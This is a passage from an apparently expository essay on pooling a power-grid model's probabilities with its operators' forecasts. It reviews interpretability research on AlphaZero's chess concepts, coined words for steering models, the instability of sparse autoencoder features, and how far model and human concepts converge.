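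The operators could still train a probe on past days to predict outages from the grid model's activations. This would give a usable probability whether or not the model believes anything, but it would be the probe's forecast, based on the model's information. The forecast would not be independent of the model's own answer, because both rest on the same sensor data. If outages happen on 10% of days and both give 0.34, multiplicative pooling would treat them as independent and combine them into 0.70. If the two differ, it is better to choose between them by their past accuracy, or to average them, before pooling with the operators' probability.

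### Concepts that people lack

The clearest case of people learning something new from a machine comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its activations that separate the line of play it selects from worse alternatives in the same position.

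The researchers kept a direction in AlphaZero's activations only if it passed two tests. To show that the concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked that this version then chose better moves in other such positions. To show that the concept was new, they checked that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than activations from human games.

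Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. This suggests that people can learn at least part of a machine's concept from examples, without a definition. But only four players took part, and practice may explain some of the gain. Their better moves also don't prove that they learned AlphaZero's concepts, because a different idea could lead to the same moves.

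Because the study kept only teachable directions, it also could not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn. For the grid operators, the result supports showing engineers many days on which the grid was in state R and then testing whether they can recognize new ones. If the engineers succeed, they can add R to their agenda and give their own probability for it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

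These examples show that a new word can steer a model, but they involve length and variety, which people already understand. In later work on the same method, researchers asked models to explain their new words and tested whether each explanation affected the model the same way as the word. Some explanations worked even though they seemed unrelated to the concept to human readers. The operators might therefore get a word for R that the model uses consistently, along with a definition that means something else to them. They could use the word to ask for the probability of an outage given R, but they would still have to check the answer against the record.

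### Whether features give a model's own partition

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to list a model's concepts instead of studying them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of the model's activation vectors as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a place or a programming error. If every autoencoder found the same features, they would be natural candidates for the model's agenda and for the premises in premise-based pooling.

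*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that the features an autoencoder finds are a model's basic units. When the researchers moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some only replaced similar features, but others added information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. They also used another autoencoder to decompose the features, and a feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts related to science, Germany and fame. Small autoencoders can therefore be incomplete, and the features in large ones may be combinations of simpler features.

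Besides size, an autoencoder's random starting values affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these values. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred from one run to another.

These findings concern sparse autoencoders, a tool for describing a model, and do not show that the model itself lacks stable concepts. The model may have stable concepts that the autoencoders divide up arbitrarily, or concepts that are not single directions. The features that do recur are better candidates for shared events than those that appear only once.

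However, an unstable description is a problem for pooling even if the underlying model is stable. In the example of the two power lines, the probability of an outage was 0.25 or 0.09, depending on the choice of premises. If different autoencoders supplied different premises, the result would depend on the size of the dictionary or its random starting values. A feature's strength also varies continuously, so somebody must choose a cut-off before the feature defines an event. There is no reason to expect one source's features to form a partition, and larger dictionaries do not simply refine smaller ones.

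### Whether concepts converge

Other evidence suggests that separately trained models learn similar representations of the world. Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is largely the default, both between networks and between networks and people. They point out that researchers can often merge parts of different neural networks, that networks seem to represent many human concepts, and that children can learn a word from a handful of examples.

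In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks by checking whether the same items are close neighbours in each. For example, if pictures of a beach and a harbour are close in a vision model, one can check whether their captions are close in a language model. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, which suggests that more capable models converge.

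However, the highest agreement scores between language and vision models were only around 0.16, where 1 means identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. Pooling also requires more than similar neighbours. Two models could agree that beaches resemble harbours and still draw the boundary of "harbour" in different places, so their probabilities would be for different events.

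Comparisons with people have a similar limitation. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models to pick the odd one out from millions of sets of three everyday objects. The 66 dimensions that best explained the choices were largely interpretable and resembled those behind human choices. But people have words for all 1,854 objects, so the study could not have revealed a concept like R.

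*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on how people sort things into categories. The models' broad categories matched people's well, but the models captured finer distinctions much less well, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. If this holds for other subjects, a model and its operators are more likely to mean the same event by "outage" than by "minor outage", and it is safer to pool their probabilities without checking definitions when the events are broad.

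The expected convergence between human and model concepts also depends on the model's training data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are more likely than AlphaZero to acquire human concepts. A grid model trained only on sensor readings is closer to AlphaZero, so its operators have less reason to assume that its concepts match theirs, even though they and the model are responding to the same grid. If the operators train several models on the readings from different starting values and each one learns to distinguish R, then R is probably a real pattern in the data. But they would still need the record of past outages to find out how R affects the probability of an outage tomorrow.
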